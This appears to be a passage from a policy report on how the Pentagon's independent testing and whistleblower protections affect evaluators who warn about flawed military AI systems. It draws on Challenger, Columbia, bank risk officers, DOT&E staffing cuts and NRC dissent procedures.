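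Warnings are more likely to be softened in a long chain of command. Suppose each manager passes on the full warning 80% of the time. With two managers between the evaluator and the Secretary, the full warning arrives 64% of the time. With five, it arrives 33% of the time. The 80% figure is invented. Real managers also influence each other, so a department where one softens bad news probably has several who do.

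A separate reporting line shortens this path and removes the manager with the most reason to block the warning. It may also make the evaluator more willing to speak, if the person her warning would annoy does not write her performance review, but it does not help an adviser who has no power.

### Why people keep quiet

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from several industries, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They worried about looking like troublemakers or damaging relationships, and some thought speaking up would make no difference. The sample is small, and many of the concerns were about matters such as pay or a colleague's competence.

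People also keep quiet about danger, even when they are at risk themselves. In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 pilots and cabin crew at a European airline. The crew members reported staying silent in about half of the situations where they had thought they should speak up about safety.

Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, studied 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain and found that employees spoke up more when they thought their manager was open to ideas. A manager's openness seems to encourage staff to speak up, but managers may also be more open with staff who bring them useful suggestions.

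People who do speak often soften the message. In an experiment in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (Rosen and Tesser, 1970), students who had to pass a message to a stranger passed on good news more readily and completely than bad news, although nobody could have blamed them for either. In companies, ambition adds to this reluctance. *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (Read, 1962) compared how 52 managers and their superiors saw the problems in the junior manager's job. The two disagreed most when the junior manager badly wanted promotion, particularly if he also distrusted his superior.

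Read's result is the best reason in this research to think it matters who writes the evaluator's performance review. But none of these studies tested whether moving people to a different reporting line makes them speak up more, and an evaluator in an independent office still has a boss and may still want promotion.

Outsiders also have trouble telling whether people are keeping quiet. Amy Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied medication errors in eight hospital units and found that the better-led units reported more of them. She concluded that their nurses were probably more willing to admit mistakes, rather than worse at their jobs. A military AI program that reports no problems may therefore have a very good model, or staff who are afraid to tell the program manager about problems.

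### The night before Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments, and the engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal. They wanted the rings to be at least 53°F, the temperature on the coldest previous launch, when hot gas had leaked past a seal. The forecast for that night was well below freezing.

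The booster managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged this advice in a conference call. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's side left the call to talk privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had supported the engineers, changed his mind, and the company told NASA to go ahead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

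The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, led by former Secretary of State William Rogers, concluded in 1986 that Thiokol's management had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer". It also found that Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, and Jesse Moore, the headquarters official above him, approved the launch without knowing that Thiokol had first advised against it or that its engineers still objected. The managers at Marshall had treated the matter as settled at their own level.

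NASA had safety staff, but nobody invited them to the call. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance also reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. All the managers involved were acting as civilians, in a civilian agency or a private company, and they still based their decisions on the schedule and the customer's wishes.

A better reporting line might not have been enough, because the engineers argued their case badly. They showed NASA the flights with damaged seals, including one on a warm day, which made temperature look unimportant. The commission later added the flights without damage. All four flights with the seals at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. An independent assessor could have made that comparison in an afternoon, but the engineers had only a few hours to prepare.

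In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had both spent years accepting a little more damage to the seals after each successful flight, until damage seemed normal. She too doubted that bad managers had simply silenced good engineers. If she is right, sending the engineers' reports to a different office would have helped only if someone there had not grown used to the damage.

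### Columbia and the photographs nobody took

NASA reorganized its safety offices after the Challenger accident, but it lost another shuttle, Columbia, seventeen years after Challenger. During Columbia's launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off and hit the shuttle's left wing. A team of engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but NASA managers dropped the request. The managers asked who had formally required the pictures, and the engineers had not used the channel that would have identified who did.

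One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and reminding his colleagues of NASA's safety posters, which told staff to say so if something was not safe. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers, later explaining that he had not wanted to go over his superiors' heads. On February 1, Columbia broke apart during reentry, killing its seven astronauts.

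The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by a retired admiral, published its report that August. It found that engineers had been required to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. The engineers couldn't prove anything without the photographs. The board also described the pressure of a February 19, 2004, deadline for the space station, which NASA had put on a countdown screensaver for its managers. At the board's request, NASA studied whether another shuttle could have rescued the crew and found that a rescue would have been difficult, but possible if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

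The board recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle program, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Direct funding mattered because the program had been paying for much of its own safety oversight. The board's recommendation for this civilian agency drew partly on its study of the Navy's nuclear propulsion and SUBSAFE programs.

Two accidents cannot show how often engineers in the same position raised a concern, were overruled and turned out to be wrong. NASA's managers heard many worries that came to nothing and could not have stopped for all of them. Banking provides better evidence because hundreds of banks went through the same crisis.

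### Risk officers in the financial crisis

A bank's chief risk officer tracks how much the bank could lose and tries to stop it from risking too much, while the chief executive usually wants the bank to grow. In these roles, they resemble an evaluator and a program manager.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked at 372 American banks as they stood in 2006 and at their stock returns from July 2007 to December 2008. They had details of the risk officer's reporting line for 85 of the larger ones. Only seven of these had a risk officer who reported directly to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. Their main estimates compare these banks with similar ones:

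| Arrangement in 2006 | Estimated difference in stock return during the crisis |
|---|---|
| Risk officer reports to the board | 24 percentage points higher |
| Risk officer reports to the chief executive | 28 percentage points lower |
| Risk officer sits on the executive board | No clear difference |
| Bank has a risk committee | 31 points lower, plus about 5 points for each meeting a year |

These effects are large. The 85 banks lost an average of 26% of their value. For a bank that would otherwise have lost that much, the estimates imply a loss of about 2% with a risk officer who reported to the board, and about 54% with one who reported to the chief executive. Taken literally, the last row means a risk committee had to meet at least seven times a year to be better than none, and the average committee met about four times.

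With so few banks, though, the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 7 to 41 points for reporting to the board and almost zero to 55 for reporting to the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues found the same pattern in the banks' profits, but they acknowledge that another characteristic of the banks could explain both the reporting line and the losses. A cautious board, for example, may hire a powerful risk officer and also avoid bad mortgages for its own reasons. They add that a strong risk officer may cost a bank money in ordinary years.

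The comparison group raises another difficulty. Most of the 85 banks either had no risk officer or had one who reported to neither the board nor the chief executive. Before the crisis, most banks had only a head of risk, who usually worked for the finance chief and had no influence on strategy. If access to the top protects a bank, these banks should have done worse than the six where the risk officer reported to the chief executive, but they did better. Perhaps a chief executive can use a risk officer to make dangerous plans look respectable, or those six banks were just unlucky.

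In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) scored the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, based partly on the risk officer's seniority. Banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities and had lower downside risk during the crisis. They also followed the banks from 2000 to 2008 and controlled for lasting differences between them, so a bank's long-standing caution cannot explain the result by itself. Their 2013 version covers 1995 to 2010 and finds that banks with higher scores had smaller losses on their worst days and earned more on their assets. This is stronger evidence than the study of thirteen banks, but it supports a combination of seniority, expertise and active committees, of which the reporting line is at most one part.

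The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later allowed a cleaner test. It required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to appoint a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Banks with at least $10 billion had to set up such a committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it.

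Neither the officers nor the committees reduced risk, and there was weak evidence that new risk officers increased it. The banks may have tried to satisfy the regulators by appointing people without real power, or they may have appointed people who weren't qualified to catch serious problems. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite earlier research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a risk officer, and who thought that having one made managers feel entitled to take more risks.

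The Dodd-Frank study looks at whether banks had a risk officer and does not establish whom each officer really reported to, so it does not contradict the earlier papers. But it suggests that requiring every military AI program to appoint a safety officer may not make those programs safer. The banks that did well had probably wanted a strong risk officer before anyone required them to hire one.

### The Pentagon's independent testers

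Congress set up the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 because it no longer trusted the armed services to judge their own weapons. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, mentions M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the office, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026), though Responsible Statecraft describes "furious objections" from opponents. In 1986, after the Army had tested its Bradley troop carrier unrealistically, Congress also made DOT&E responsible for overseeing live-fire tests.

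The director, a civilian by law, reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary. The office must approve test plans and report results for any program expected to cost more than $525 million in research and development, or more than $3 billion to buy, in 2020 dollars (Albon 2025, *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*). It can also add programs to its oversight list. If the snow evaluator worked there, the program manager could not rate her or edit her report.

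When Hegseth ordered the office down to 30 civilians in May 2025, it had 126 authorized civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Other counts are lower. The Pentagon gave the number of civilians as 82, and the posts in a table that GAO published in June 2026 add up to 89:

| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
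|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office has regained some posts, especially in cyber and space, but the group that tests land weapons is about a quarter of its former size. Hegseth also gave officials seven days to end the office's contractor support. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reports that the Institute for Defense Analyses, which supplied much of the office's analysis, had to stop all of its work for the office. Military Times reported that the order requires the Deputy Secretary to review any new contractor support. The office can still say what it likes about a weapon, but it needs approval from above to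 hire outside analysts who might help it produce findings.

The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years in which it never fell below 237. GAO's figures work out at about three programs per civilian post before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026. The ratio would have risen much more if the list had not shrunk. Some of the dropped programs had finished testing, the Pentagon had canceled or merged others, and the oversight office decided that some no longer needed oversight. The dropped programs included a new Army assault aircraft, according to an earlier letter from the Office of Senator Warren. In the same letter, her office complains that the Pentagon told the senator the list had 251 programs two days before the oversight office's website showed 94 fewer.

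### What the Pentagon wanted

Hegseth said the cuts would remove redundant work identified by an internal review and save more than $300 million a year. His spokesman, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*, said they would return the office to its intended role as an oversight body and show greater trust in the services. This argument is sensible, because the services already run the tests and a central office that attends every meeting may duplicate their work. A soldier without a drone detector is also at risk, and Hegseth later defended his wider reforms by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

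The money is a weaker reason than the speed. Capaccio reported for Bloomberg that Congress was about to approve $839 billion in defense spending, and $300 million is about 0.04% of that. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the memo did not explain who did the review, how they arrived at exactly 30 people, or where the $300 million came from. Congress asked for a report on the effects within 60 days of passing its 2026 spending law, but the office had not sent one by May 2026.

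Several anonymous sources told Albon that the final provocation was the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the President's $175 billion missile defense project. They also described long-standing friction with the services and a new desire for quick successes. The sources may have had their own grievances, and the Pentagon gave a different account. But if they were right, the office lost staff partly because it exercised its independence over a program its superiors cared about, and its remaining staff will presumably keep that in mind.

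The legal protections did not prevent any of this. The President must explain to Congress why he removes a director, but in May 2025 the post had only an acting director, Raymond O'Toole. Hegseth replaced him in the same memo with Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation. Quade was still filling in when DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in March. He wrote in the introduction that the office had kept its objectivity and independence, but he also promised to support Hegseth's reforms and speed up the delivery of weapons, which is at least awkward for an independent assessor.

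### Losing a seat at the table

The reorganization also removed the office's deputy directors, who belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of the civil service. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) explains that this rank gave them roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services. The office gave their title to ordinary evaluators, who also kept their old jobs. The evaluators hold the civil service grade GS-15, which the military usually treats as equal to a colonel.

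Rank matters more than it should when an office deals with generals. The Office of Senator Warren quotes GAO's finding that the senior deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the officers who led weapon programs, and that the services had taken its views on testing more seriously as a result. Now, an evaluator with bad news about a general's program is represented by a deputy whose grade is equivalent to a colonel's. The director was trying to make the deputies supervisors again, though still at the lower grade.

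The deputies had also stayed on when administrations changed. Directors are political appointees, and without permanent deputies, a new director may have nobody to tell them which program manager promised to fix what.

Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. The director must write an annual report to Congress, with an unclassified version if the main one is restricted. By July 31, 2026, all the unclassified annual reports had disappeared from the office's website, according to the Office of Senator Warren. Terrill (2026) wrote in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that members of Congress were demanding an explanation. The removal disables some of what Feaver calls fire alarms, because a journalist or a worried engineer in another program can no longer look up what went wrong in earlier tests.

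### Testing AI with fewer testers

The spending thresholds for the office's oversight suit ships and aircraft better than AI. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded four technology companies contracts worth up to $800 million in total to develop military uses of their general-purpose models, according to Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*. The contracts average up to $200 million each, well under the $525 million in research spending that would require the office's oversight. An inexpensive model can still be dangerous because the Pentagon can copy it onto thousands of drones at little extra cost.

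Developers in a hurry can also use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster buying route that skips many of the usual steps. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route, according to Military Times, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them. GAO reports that the office's evaluators worried the services could use the route to avoid some combat-realistic testing, but they did not name a program that had done so. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should require the office to oversee these efforts.

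Some of the lost expertise matters particularly for AI. The reorganization abolished the office's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and evaluators told GAO about gaps in electronic warfare. War on the Rocks (2025) cites AI guidance that fails under enemy jamming as an example of a problem combat testing should catch. An evaluator who knows little about jamming might test the guidance only on a range without it and honestly report that the guidance works.

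In the office's annual report, Quade calls for better test ranges, up-to-date expertise and more simulation to meet the demands of AI. He also wants the office to use data from the whole life of a system, including the contractor's own tests and early use in the field. This could work well for software, which changes too often for one big trial at the end. But a smaller office will then be judging AI systems partly on evidence from the people who built them, and it would need staff with the time to notice gaps in that evidence, such as a lack of images taken in snow.

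None of this has yet led to a known AI failure. The office assesses particular systems in use, and even with 126 people it could not have inspected every model in the department. But the Responsible AI Division had three people in February 2026, so the Pentagon has no other large central team ready to take over.

### What independence costs

The most common complaint about independent testers is that they cause delay. Defense Daily's *Gilmore*, an article about J. Michael Gilmore, a former director of the test office, shows that the House Armed Services Committee already had this worry during an earlier round of reforms. The committee was looking for anyone who could slow down a purchase, and it chose the test office as the first target for closer oversight. Gilmore replied that tests could not sacrifice rigor to save time and money. Both had a point, since the committee could see when a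 weapon was late but would have no record of the failures that testing prevented.

Outsiders also tend to arrive late. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers in a program's early planning and test repeatedly, because a fault costs less to fix before the design is finished. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's thirteen recommendations. But a tester who helps plan a system for two years may grow attached to it, or may not want to admit she missed something in the first month. This is why the operational test office is allowed only to advise on developmental tests.

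Evaluators outside a program can also have more trouble getting information than engineers inside it. The director has a legal right to the department's test records, but GAO found that the loss of secure offices made it harder for evaluators to work on classified programs. The Institute for Defense Analyses also ran the database of test results, so stopping its contract cut the evaluators off from the data for two months.

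Finally, a program manager can ignore an outsider more easily than a member of his own team. A major weapon generally cannot go into full production until the director has reported on its tests, but the report does not have to be favorable. The engineers at Thiokol briefly had more power than the director, even though they had no independence. On the night before the Challenger launch, they advised waiting for warmer weather. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. NASA would have had to wait if Thiokol's own managers had not changed their minds.

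## What can officers, civil servants and contractors do when they are overruled?

On paper, an ordinary career civil servant has the most freedom to take a technical warning outside her agency. She can resign, and the law protects her even if she gives a reporter unclassified evidence of a serious danger. An officer can write to Congress or an inspector general, but must obey lawful orders in the meantime. A contractor's employee can leave and can sue over retaliation, but the law protects her disclosures to a shorter list of recipients. In 2026 the government moved about 8,000 federal employees, nearly all of them senior, into a new category with weaker protection. Few evaluators are that senior, but some of the people who would have to pass on their warnings hold positions at that level.

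### The same evaluator in three jobs

Suppose the program manager has read the evaluator's report about the school buses and decided to send the detector to a cold country anyway. The evaluator's options depend on who employs her. The table gives the usual rules under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the Military Whistleblower Protection Act (section 1034 of title 10), section 2302 of title 5 for civil servants, and section 4701 of title 10 for defense contractors. Intelligence agencies have separate rules.

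| | Officer or enlisted specialist | Civil servant | Contractor's employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must she obey?** | Yes, if the order is lawful; refusing is a crime | Generally yes, or she risks dismissal | She obeys her firm, or risks dismissal |
| **Can she resign?** | An officer needs approval; an enlisted specialist must normally finish her term | Yes | Yes |
| **Who decides her promotion?** | Mostly boards of senior members of her service, who read her superiors' reports | Her managers and the officials who fill higher-graded jobs | The firm's managers |
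| **Whom can she tell with legal protection?** | Congress, inspectors general, auditors, law enforcement, her chain of command | Almost anyone, if the information is unclassified and no law forbids its release | Congress, inspectors general, GAO, law enforcement, courts, contract officials, the firm's own investigators |
| **Who investigates retaliation?** | An inspector general | The Office of Special Counsel | The Pentagon's inspector general |
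| **Who can put it right?** | Her service's secretary, or a board that corrects military records | The Merit Systems Protection Board, then a federal court | The head of the agency, or a federal court if that takes more than 210 days |

Military courts presume that an order is lawful, and an order to stop testing the detector in snow almost certainly would be. An order to sign a report saying it had passed those tests would be unlawful, because making a false official statement is a military crime. So a captain can refuse to lie about the test results, but she can't insist on continuing the tests. A civil servant is in much the same position, except that she risks her job rather than prison if she disobeys. The law also protects her if she refuses an order that would require her to break a law, rule or regulation.

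The burden of proof differs too. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Military Whistleblowers* lists four things an investigator must establish to find that someone retaliated against a service member: (1) she made a protected communication, or someone thought she had; (2) someone took or threatened an unfavorable action against her, or withheld a favorable one; (3) the person responsible knew about the communication; and (4) the same thing would not have happened without it.

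That last question is often the hardest, because a resentful superior can usually find something else to criticize. If an investigator thinks it 60% likely that the captain would have received the same poor evaluation anyway, the captain loses, because the military standard is whatever is more likely than not. A civil servant or contractor with the same evidence would probably win, because the agency or firm has to prove its innocent explanation by the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence.

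An officer who retaliates against a dissenter may risk more than a civilian manager would. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces* reproduces an article of military law that makes it a crime to threaten or take a personnel action in retaliation for a protected communication. A civilian manager could be disciplined for this but generally not court-martialed. On this point, a dissenter might be slightly safer under a uniformed boss, if another officer is willing to bring charges.

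An official who is annoyed with a contractor's employee can ask the firm to take that person off the work. Section 4701 generally forbids the firm to retaliate, even at an official's request, unless the request is a directive that leaves the firm no choice and the official has the authority to give it.

### When a resignation is worth something

Robert Bacher's advance resignation from Los Alamos carried weight because the Army needed him and he was free to leave. A modern officer can't count on either condition. Her service may refuse her resignation while she still owes it years for her training, and it will assign someone else to her post when she leaves.

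Civil servants and contractors can leave, but this puts pressure on a manager only if the manager wants them to stay. In spring 2025 the Pentagon was paying civilians to leave, so an evaluator's threat to resign might have had little effect. That April, nearly all the staff of the Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists inside the AI office, resigned after Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had sidelined them, and the Pentagon let the unit close.

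Resigning also ends an expert's access to the system she is worried about. She can describe the snow pictures she remembers, as far as secrecy rules allow, but she can't find out whether anyone has fixed the detector. Resigning may still be honorable, and doing it publicly can attract attention, but it is a rather poor way to get more snow tests.

### "A substantial and specific danger"

Whistleblower laws protect reports of certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as lawbreaking and gross mismanagement, and of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The snow evaluator's warning would fit best as a report of danger, because her manager has broken no law by accepting a risk, and civil service law generally does not protect disagreement with a lawful policy decision.

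A civil servant who reports a danger needs only a reasonable belief that her evidence shows one, not proof that it exists. But in a 2008 decision about Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court said it would consider how likely the harm was, when it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers had told the Washington Post that only two officers were patrolling a parkway that needed four, which a court can understand fairly easily.

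AI risks are harder to fit to the test. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the nature and timing of AI dangers may be very hard to predict, and that experts disagree about them. The engineer whose parts-ordering agent approves its own orders may think there is a 2% chance that a similar agent will cause a serious accident within five years. If thousands of lives were at stake, that would be well worth reporting. But 2% may not sound substantial, "a similar agent" is not specific, and the engineer's own agent has bought only the right parts so far.

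One proposal that Hastings-Woodhouse describes would protect anyone who reasonably believes that her disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. This would cover the engineer's 2%. It might also cover someone who thinks all military AI is dangerous and discloses whatever she comes across, so a court would still have to decide which beliefs were reasonable. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a more cautious bill that senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect people who work for AI developers but keeps the words "substantial and specific danger".

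The test matters less to officers and civil servants who choose carefully whom they tell. The law protects an officer's lawful letter to a member of Congress or an inspector general whatever its subject, so she could send the snow pictures without arguing about how likely the danger is. Civil servants have similar protection for lawful disclosures to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. A contractor's employee must meet the test whoever she tells, unless she is reporting another listed kind of wrongdoing. Contractors' employees often run the technical trials, yet they have the greatest need to show that a danger is specific.

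### What secrecy takes away

If the images came from a secret drone, the civil servant loses her main advantage, which is being able to tell a reporter or an outside professor. She may still tell an inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or, in some cases, Congress, but the person she tells must also have the right clearance. Perhaps very few people have both that clearance and enough knowledge of image recognition to understand her concern.

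An evaluator also depends on her security clearance. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review whether an agency was right to deny one. An agency that would struggle to fire an evaluator for her opinions can therefore sometimes remove her by judging her untrustworthy and revoking her clearance, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with Oppenheimer. Congress has since forbidden agencies to withdraw a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure, and a panel of inspectors general can review such cases. But a review can take a long time, and meanwhile the employee cannot enter the building where the test results are kept.

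Officers, civil servants and contractors can all lose their security clearances. An officer without a clearance keeps her rank and salary while her service finds her other work. A contractor's employee may be worse off, because her firm has little work for someone who cannot enter the customer's building.

### Making somebody answer the objection

Protection from retaliation keeps the evaluator in her job, but it doesn't get anyone to look at the snow pictures. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes dissent channels meant for reporting a disagreement from those meant for resolving it. Under the State Department's channel, a diplomat can send a cable criticizing a policy and expect a reply, but nobody has to settle who is right. That is reasonable for foreign policy, where disagreements are often about values. But whether a model can recognize a bus in snow is a factual question that a few competent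 people could answer.

At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, employees who object to a document can file a "non-concurrence" while it is still under review, according to an NRC presentation. Once the agency has taken a position, employees and contractors can file a differing professional opinion.

NRC (2023), a management directive, describes the second process. An employee should first talk to her supervisor, which the agency expects to settle most disagreements. If that fails, she submits a form. If her case is accepted, a program manager for differing views helps assign it to a senior official, usually the head of an office or region. That official works with her and others to set up a review panel of employees who know the subject. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the panel has three members, ideally from outside her chain of command.

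After the panel writes its report, the senior official must give the objector a decision with reasons and set completion dates for any follow-up work. If she disagrees, she can appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners themselves. The senior official must explain the contested points in writing. If she would rather not give her name, someone else, such as a willing manager, can act for her throughout. Contractors can ask the agency to pay for the time they spend preparing an objection, which removes one reason for a firm to discourage objections.

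In 2008, for example, someone objected to the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was closing a long-running safety question about whether debris from a broken pipe could clog a reactor's emergency cooling pumps. That November, Eric Leeds appointed three colleagues to look into the objection (*Ad Hoc Review Panel*, Leeds 2008). The documents later released include Leeds's July 2009 statement for the appeal and memos to the agency's top manager, so the public could then follow the dispute (NRC 2010). But Leeds ran the office that regulated reactors, so he was probably deciding a complaint about his own staff's work.

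The process is also slow. The directive's goals are 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal, or about ten months. A reactor will probably still be in use after that time, but an AI company may have replaced its model twice. Officials can act immediately on an urgent danger, and the 2023 directive introduced a faster route, but the employee can't halt anything herself. For AI, the Pentagon would need a panel that could meet within days, and preferably a rule about whether the system stays in use during the panel's review.

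Few people seem to use these channels. The NRC, which has several thousand employees, charted its non-concurrences from 2007 to 2019 on a scale that stops at 25 a year. Perhaps staff do settle most disagreements with their supervisors. But Hastings-Woodhouse reports that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally happened despite formal bans. The NRC commissioned its own study of reprisals in 2018 and used it in revising the directive. In June 2025, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), former commissioners, managers and staff met to discuss the agency's culture and spent part of the workshop on how to improve the dissent process. This suggests that people with long experience of the process think it is worth keeping but does not yet work well enough.

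A Pentagon dissent channel would also need legal backing. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Office of Special Counsel has called it "untested" whether whistleblower law covers the use of a dissent channel. An evaluator could follow the official procedure and still have no legal protection for what she wrote.

### A new category of civil servant

In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets the government's personnel rules, completed a rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career officials who influence policy. Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) reported that the rule was estimated to affect 50,000 employees and that about 94% of public comments had opposed the proposal.

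Trump's order of June 3 was narrower. FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career* reports that the order moved about 8,000 employees, roughly 97% of them at grade GS-15 or above. The Pentagon had the most entries on the list, with more than 1,600 position codes. An official said there were no plans to add more job titles, but by August the State Department was looking for more positions to convert, according to Heckman's *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (2026).

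Employees in the new category lose the right to advance notice of a dismissal and to appeal it to the Merit Systems Protection Board. More importantly for a dissenter, they can't take a claim of whistleblower retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel, because section 2302 excludes policy-making positions from its protections (Congressional Research Service, *Schedule Policy/Career*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* reports that each agency must instead set up its own process for hearing such claims.

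The government's case rests on democratic control: the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* argues that an elected president needs to be able to remove officials who shape policy. It says that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove a seriously poor performer. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, said employees could hold any political views but could not let them interfere with "lawful orders and policy directives". Feaver's defense of civilians' right to be wrong partly supports the government's case, at least against senior officials who quietly block lawful decisions.

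OPM also says that the rule preserves whistleblower protections and forbids loyalty tests. Retaliation remains against the rules, but the agency accused of it now decides whether it occurred. *Everything You Need to Know (and Ask!) About OPM's New Schedule Policy/Career Role*, from the science policy group FAS, had raised the concern that weaker protection would expose scientific and technical specialists to political pressure. Unions and other groups are challenging the policy in court.

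The order's direct effect on AI staff looks small. The appendix in the White House text lists only one title under the Pentagon's AI office, "Special Projects Lead". It also lists the director of the Defense Logistics Agency's AI office and several Air Force technical directors and advisers. The list is unlikely to include a GS-13 evaluator with snow pictures, but it may include the technical director two levels above her, who has to tell a general that the detector isn't ready.

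The wording could also cover more junior staff later. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government's reading of "policy" work can include people who merely view or circulate unpublished policy proposals, as an evaluator does when commenting on a draft AI testing standard. New technical staff can also be vulnerable because an agency can usually dismiss people more easily during probation, which may last three years for new appointees, according to a USAJOBS advertisement for a Pentagon cyber post.

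### Fewer civilians and warier inspectors

The Pentagon lost 78,000 civilian employees in 2025, a little over a tenth of the total. Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim*, which covers a GAO report on the cuts, reports that about 110,000 people left and about 30,000 were hired. Hegseth had first aimed to cut 5 to 8%. When the department announced that target in February 2025, a senior personnel official said the aim was to refocus on the president's priorities and readiness, and that keeping people whose work was not mission-critical was not in the public interest.

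That may well have been true of many posts, but GAO found that the department had not consistently analyzed the effects of the cuts and had no plan to learn from them. Officials agreed that they should make one. Since the Pentagon has no full list of its AI specialists, it probably doesn't know how many of the 78,000 could have recognized a faulty test. An overruled evaluator is also likely to have fewer experienced colleagues to ask whether she is being unreasonable.

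Inspectors general matter to all three groups, but most to officers. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general. On September 30 that year, Hegseth told generals and admirals that the complaint process had been "weaponized" in favor of complainers and poor performers. He promised to end frivolous, anonymous and repeat complaints, as well as long waits for people under investigation. At the time, the Pentagon inspector general's office was investigating Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal.

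Hegseth had a point about delays. GAO found in 2015 that the Pentagon inspector general's investigations of retaliation against service members took 526 days on average, nearly three times the department's own limit of 180. An unfounded complaint could hold up an innocent officer's promotion for that long. Delay also hurts the person complaining, who may have moved to another post before anyone interviews her boss. Restricting anonymous complaints is harder to justify, because people reporting an officer they work for are among those with the most reason to hide their names. Hegseth's speech could not repeal section 1034, so inspectors still have to deal with complaints of retaliation, but a captain who heard it might reasonably decide not to share the snow pictures.

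### What winning looks like

The civil servant's stronger rights can take years to enforce. Teresa Chambers spoke to the Washington Post in late 2003 and lost her job in 2004. The Merit Systems Protection Board ordered her reinstatement in January 2011. This took about seven years even though the danger she described was unclassified and easy to understand, a national newspaper covered it, and a court eventually ruled in her favor.

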